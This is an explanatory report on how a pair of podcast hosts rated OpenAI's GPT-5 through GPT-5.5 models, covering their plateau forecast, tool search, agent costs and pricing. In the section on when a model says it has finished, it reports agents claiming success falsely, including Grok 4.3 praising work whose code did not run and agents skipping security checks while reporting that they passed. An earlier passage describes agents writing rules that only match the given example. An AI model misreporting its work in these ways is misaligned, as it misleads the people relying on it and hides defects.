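In thezvi's *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz called the release botched and overhyped, but thought that at least two of the three main versions, and probably all three, were the best in their class. He was more generous about the model than the brothers sound in the digest. But he couldn't judge its coding, because he had been too busy to code since before Opus 4 came out. In thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he noted that many programmers had found GPT-5 too slow in Cursor, a popular AI code editor, and that OpenAI said it had since doubled the speed there,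 so a complaint from launch day could be out of date within the week.

Another difficulty was that people using "GPT-5" were not all using the same thing. Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes gave people the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation. On one independent ranking, GPT-5 came top at high reasoning effort but fell below GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. Chris could avoid ChatGPT's automatic switching, because developers choose the setting in the API. But in 2026 he put GPT-5.4 on its lowest setting within hours. The August notes don't include the setting he used for GPT-5, but if he did the same then, he was judging a much weaker model than the one at the top of the ranking.

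The brothers returned to GPT-5 a week later, in a segment that filled the first half hour of the episode and also covered their "Thoughts on Future of AI Models." Later in the episode, they discussed what they needed from the next models, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro. They may have said whether they were still using GPT-5 after the excitement wore off, but the notes don't include this.

### The plateau forecast

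According to Castbox's digest, the hosts predicted in the launch special that improvements in models would level off and that progress would come from what people built with them. The digest doesn't record which brother made the prediction, how long he expected the plateau to last or how confident he was.

Many people were thinking along the same lines. A week after the launch, the panel on IBM's *Perplexity’s bid for Chrome, Grok Imagine and GPT-5 check-in* discussed whether AI development was plateauing. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) later described a wider shift from great excitement about o1 and o3 in early 2025 to much longer forecasts in the second half of the year. The prediction also suited the brothers' business. They had opened the special by advertising a new version of Simtheory, and if models stop improving, customers have more reason to care about the software built around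 the models.

OpenAI's next few months seemed to support the forecast. On 1 December the company reportedly declared a "code red" because of competition from Google's Gemini 3 and others, and it announced GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, as Willison noted. The brothers were unimpressed. According to the notes for their 12 December episode of This Day in AI Podcast, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.2 in a head-to-head comparison. The chapter titles include complaints about verbosity, hype and trouble with tool calls.

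The most prominent test in the notes is one in which GPT-5.2 failed to identify Ivan Milat, an Australian serial killer, even though the text it was shown included the words "serial killer". But OpenAI trains its models to be cautious about identifying real people in pictures, and it's unclear from the notes whether GPT-5.2 guessed wrong or declined to name him. The complaints about tool calls matter more to a programmer.

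But the same comparison counts against a general plateau. OpenAI had fallen behind while its rivals kept improving, and GPT-5.2 lost to Google and Anthropic models that had not existed in August. The hosts had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chapter called "It's REALLY good" in October and announced in November that Claude Opus 4.5 "shocks".

In February 2026 one of the hosts asked on This Day in AI Podcast, "Am I even needed anymore?" GPT-5.4 arrived a month later and was OpenAI's first truly competitive response to Claude, with better reasoning and tool calling, according to StationLM's summary of that month's episode. The brothers were now using agents to build working copies of Microsoft Teams and Trello in under half an hour. They were right that applications would matter more, since a model can't deploy a program without software that lets it do so, but they were wrong about the plateau,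 because within seven months better models had done a large part in making those applications possible.

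## Why did he rate OpenAI's models more highly in 2026?

Chris Sharkey rated OpenAI's models more highly in 2026 because they got better at working through long jobs in an agentic loop without his help, which was now what he wanted most from a model. GPT-5.4 partly met that need in March. By early May, GPT-5.5 had replaced Claude Opus as his default, partly because both brothers disliked a new version of Opus.

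The brothers had covered GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model specialised for programming, on 6 February, in the same episode as Claude Opus 4.6. StationLM's listing for This Day in AI Podcast gives only that episode's topics, so it doesn't show what Chris thought. A month later, Michael said OpenAI had had no model comparable to Opus 4.6 until GPT-5.4.

### A few hours with GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 completed one of Chris's two launch-day tasks and seemed to have solved the other after 40 minutes. He called it "a no nonsense model" in the GPT-5.4 episode of This Day in AI Podcast. The model made a plan and worked through it with little chatter between tool calls, then wrote an upbeat summary.

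He disliked how slow the model was. The transcript has him calling it a "plotter", but he probably said "plodder", the word in the podcast's chapter list. He had already set it to its lowest thinking level, where he said it was still performing "all right".

The 40-minute success presumably came at a higher setting than the one he had moved to, and he didn't say whether the lowest setting could have solved the same problem. Someone who copied his final setup might therefore get the speed but not the result that impressed him.

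Michael was excited by OpenAI's claim of a big improvement in computer use, in which a model looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. Chris agreed that it was "big" and that they should test it, but he no longer needed it much. His agents could already do nearly everything he wanted by running terminal commands and controlling a web browser. Computer use also takes many more steps, which makes it expensive. Besides desktop programs like Photoshop, he could think of few cases where he would need it.

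The episode's most impressive demonstrations are weak evidence about GPT-5.4. Michael had set an agent to copy Trello, the project-management tool, the night before, and GPT-5.4 wasn't released until that morning, Australian time. He didn't say which model built the Trello copy or the copy of Microsoft Teams. Much of the brothers' excitement that day was about agents in general, and using Claude had excited them in the same way for months.

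### Tool search

Chris picked out a feature called tool search, which OpenAI had added to its API with GPT-5.4. To use a tool, a model needs a definition of what the tool does and what information to supply. Developers normally send the full definition of every tool, and in an agentic loop they resend them all at every step. With tool search, the model first gets only a short description of each tool, then loads the full definition of a tool when it needs to use it.

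Suppose an agent has 100 tools, each with a 200-token definition, and takes 30 steps to finish a job. Sending all the definitions at every step uses 600,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 at GPT-5.4's input price of $2.50 per million. If the short descriptions take 20 tokens each and the agent needs three full definitions, each step uses 2,600 tokens instead of 20,000. The total falls to 78,000 tokens, or about 20 cents. Discounts for repeated text would reduce both figures. The shorter list also leaves more of the context window for the job.

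The brothers had already built a version of this for Simtheory because they found long loops used far too many tokens without it. So the feature didn't let Chris do anything new, but it saved other developers from building their own. His existing skills also worked with GPT-5.4 straight away, which he needed before he could consider replacing Claude. If he'd had to rewrite everything, the model would have needed to be much better to be worth switching to.

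### "My skills are useless"

"I say this as a programmer, my skills are useless," Chris said in the episode's most quoted remark. "I'm done." He had been helping people connect AI models to their own systems through MCP, the standard for such connections, and had planned to make videos teaching businesses to write the code. Now he thought the videos would be pointless, and said people needed to learn how to ask for what they want. One client wanted to search about 250 podcasts and a collection of documents. According to Chris, an agent worked out how to download the recordings, built the index and the search tools, and made it all available without anyone writing code.

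Michael objected that experienced engineers underestimate how much their knowledge improves their instructions, especially on a project they know well. Chris told him he was wrong, arguing that a newcomer could have an agent map the code of an unfamiliar project, then write skills that explain how to add, test and deploy a feature. Michael gave in almost immediately.

Chris shouldn't have rated them more highly, because he supplied good evidence for Michael's side about 15 minutes later. He said that when something isn't working well, he looks at the code and often finds that the agent has written crude rules to match the exact example he gave. He then tells it to use a cheap AI model for that step instead. To do this, he has to suspect a problem, read the code, recognise a bad design and know a better one. An amateur might see the example work and assume the rest would too.

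His claim is more believable if it means he rarely needs to type code himself. He had used GPT-5.4 for only a few hours and was describing months of work with agents, so the claim isn't really a compliment to that model.

### What an agent run costs

Chris felt "a sense of relief" at GPT-5.4's price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, because he was used to paying Anthropic's prices. But Michael pointed out that GPT-5.2 had cost less, at $1.75 per million input tokens.

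GPT-5.4 Pro cost $30 and $180, 12 times as much. Chris joked that one of his organs, maybe his spleen or his liver, was having a physical reaction. He also suspected that the high price helps OpenAI, because it can boast about benchmark scores that few people can afford to check. That is a reasonable worry when it comes to small companies, though a well-funded laboratory could afford to run the tests. Chris accepted that some industry could probably justify the price, but doubted the model would be enough of an improvement.

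To see the difference in a long agent job, suppose a model takes 20 steps. At each step, it reads an average of 40,000 tokens of instructions, code and earlier results and writes 2,000 tokens, including its thinking. The job uses 800,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. The table gives the cost at early 2026 list prices, without discounts for repeated text.

| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the job |
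|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $5.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | $30 | $180 | $31.20 |

Chris had deleted Pro from Simtheory because he feared spending $1,000 "in a few minutes". He was exaggerating, but Pro was still too expensive to leave running in the background. Five of these jobs running at once would cost $156, so if each round took 20 minutes, he would spend $1,000 in a little over two hours.

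Filling GPT-4's larger context window cost $1.97 in 2023. The same prompt would cost 8 cents with GPT-5.4, because each token had become 24 times cheaper. But filling GPT-5.4's million-token window would cost at least $2.50, more than the price per request that had worried Chris three years earlier.

### GPT-5.5 becomes his "go-to model"

The brothers did not expect much from GPT-5.5. In an April episode, before either had tried it, one of them said he didn't believe "for a second" the benchmarks that put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. In the same episode, one host said he kept going back to Opus 4.7 because he wanted the best model for real work. This was almost certainly Chris, since, according to the show notes, Mike was returning to the older Opus 4.6.

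Two weeks later, Chris said that he had switched back to Opus 4.6 as well, because Michael had told him how bad 4.7 was. Then he lost hours to the problem that GPT-5.5 solved "instantly and comprehensively", according to StationLM's transcript of the May episode. He now called GPT-5.5 "basically my go-to model" and said it could solve every problem in his work as well as Opus could, so he preferred it for the way it worked rather than for greater ability.

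His most specific praise was for how GPT-5.5 handled jobs that outgrew the context window. Simtheory trims older material, so the model has to keep working toward the overall goal with an incomplete record. After a cut, Opus would sometimes greet Chris and promise to get started when it had already been working for half an hour. It still finished the job, but it looked silly. Chris said he never saw this from GPT-5.5 running on the same code. He also found that GPT-5.5 kept trying when a step failed, and that it was the first of OpenAI's main GPT models to work consistently in his loops.

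He made an exception for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, but not for GPT-5.4 itself, even though in March he had said it had "all the check marks" for this kind of work. Michael's opinion fell further. In March he had said that OpenAI finally had a model comparable to Opus, but in May he said he hadn't thought GPT-5.4 was that great and had always ended up back on Opus. Both had given their March verdicts after a couple of hours, so it's not surprising that they changed their minds.

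The best evidence against GPT-5.5 is Michael's story of the mistake from which only Opus recovered. Just before recording, the brothers were racing to connect Simtheory to OpenAI's new real-time voice model, and he had Opus 4.6 working on the job in another tab as a hedge. Both models used the wrong endpoint, the address to which a program sends its requests. (The host who tells the story credits the other with calling GPT-5.5 "no nonsense", which makes him Michael.)

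This counts against Chris's account, because recovering from errors was one of the things he had praised. It's also a fairer comparison than his own rescue story, since both models had the same task at about the same time. But the task involved a product so new that both models had probably seen little about it in training. Michael otherwise agreed with much of what Chris said. He found GPT-5.5 faster than Opus and better at understanding large codebases, though he didn't think it was more intelligent than its predecessors.

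Neither brother liked its writing. Michael's diss track for the model was called "Watch My Spud", after its nickname, and Chris called the track "the worst one ever". He complained that the lyrics made no sense and were dated, with the model comparing itself to autocomplete. A listener who wanted a model for writing songs could reasonably have stayed with Opus after that episode.

### When a model says it has finished

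Chris's habit of setting a goal and leaving makes it hard for him to catch an agent that skips a security check and reports that it passed. He'll find out quickly if the program doesn't run, but he may not discover the skipped check for months, and a smoother closing summary from the agent makes him less likely to look.

He saw an obvious false report in May while testing Grok 4.3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It told him how well they had done on the task, although its code didn't work. It also produced an endless stream of love hearts, and he had to kill the process. A false report would be much harder to spot from a model that writes calmly and usually succeeds.

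To measure this, Chris would need to give a model jobs that can't be completed, such as fixing a file that doesn't exist, and count how often it claims success. He could test for invented answers in a similar way, by asking questions the model doesn't know the answer to and counting how often it fails to say so. Days of successful work with GPT-5.5 are good evidence that it's useful to him, but he can't work out either rate from them because he only learns about the mistakes he notices.

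### Will tokens get cheaper?

GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had also raised the price with earlier releases. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5, $1.75 for GPT-5.2, $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for GPT-5.5, a fourfold increase in under nine months. One of the hosts said in May that he thought GPT-5.5 was "the first release that went up", but Michael's own comparison in March had already shown that this was wrong.

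One host thought GPT-5.5 was probably "a lot cheaper" than Opus overall, despite its higher price per token, because on its low setting it used far fewer thinking tokens. At the prices in the table, with equal input, GPT-5.5 is cheaper than Opus 4.7 if it uses less than five-sixths as many output tokens. That seems quite possible, but he gave no bills to support his claim.

Developers also had less control over those tokens. One host explained in April that recent models had replaced a fixed thinking budget with a general effort level, such as medium or high. On a hard enough task, a model could use up its whole output limit on thinking and return no answer. To avoid paying for a failed response, developers had to set a very high output limit and accept an unpredictable cost.

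The hosts then argued about why OpenAI and Anthropic were building so many apps. One compared selling tokens to selling oil. He said that if the companies could supply tokens profitably, they would concentrate on doing it more cheaply, so their move into apps suggested they knew costs might not fall. The other thought the companies might instead expect the price of models to fall towards zero, and so need apps to keep their customers.

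Both explanations fit, so the apps don't settle the question. The first also has a problem. In April, one host had guessed that Opus 4.7 cost Anthropic about $3 per million tokens to run, based on what other companies charged to host the Chinese model GLM 5.1. He admitted he was making the figure up, but if it was anywhere near right, Anthropic was making money at its $5 API price and losing it elsewhere, such as on subscriptions that let heavy users consume far more than they pay for.

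A better argument for high prices was that each generation of models needs more computing power to train and run. But the price of any given level of ability has fallen a great deal while models have kept improving, which counts against the stronger claim that prices would fall only if progress stopped and companies could compete only on efficiency. GPT-5.4 mini cost 75 cents per million input tokens, an eightieth of the launch price of GPT-4's larger version, and Chris thought it was good at agentic work, which GPT-4 could barely do. The price of OpenAI's newest model has gone up, and so has the number of tokens people use once they can hand over whole jobs.

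Both increases were affecting Chris. In March he said five loops at once was about his limit, and in May one of the hosts, probably Chris, was running six to ten. The same host ended the GPT-5.5 episode by saying that nobody had "blown everyone away" and that he really wanted something like GPT-5.4 mini that could do a day's work "without costing a fortune".

### After May

That episode, from 8 May 2026, was still the newest with a transcript on StationLM's list in early June. The brothers may well have reviewed OpenAI's later models, but the transcripts stop too early to include Chris's opinion of them. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports that the company later released GPT-5.6 in three versions, the best of which, Sol, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable on some benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI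 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence.
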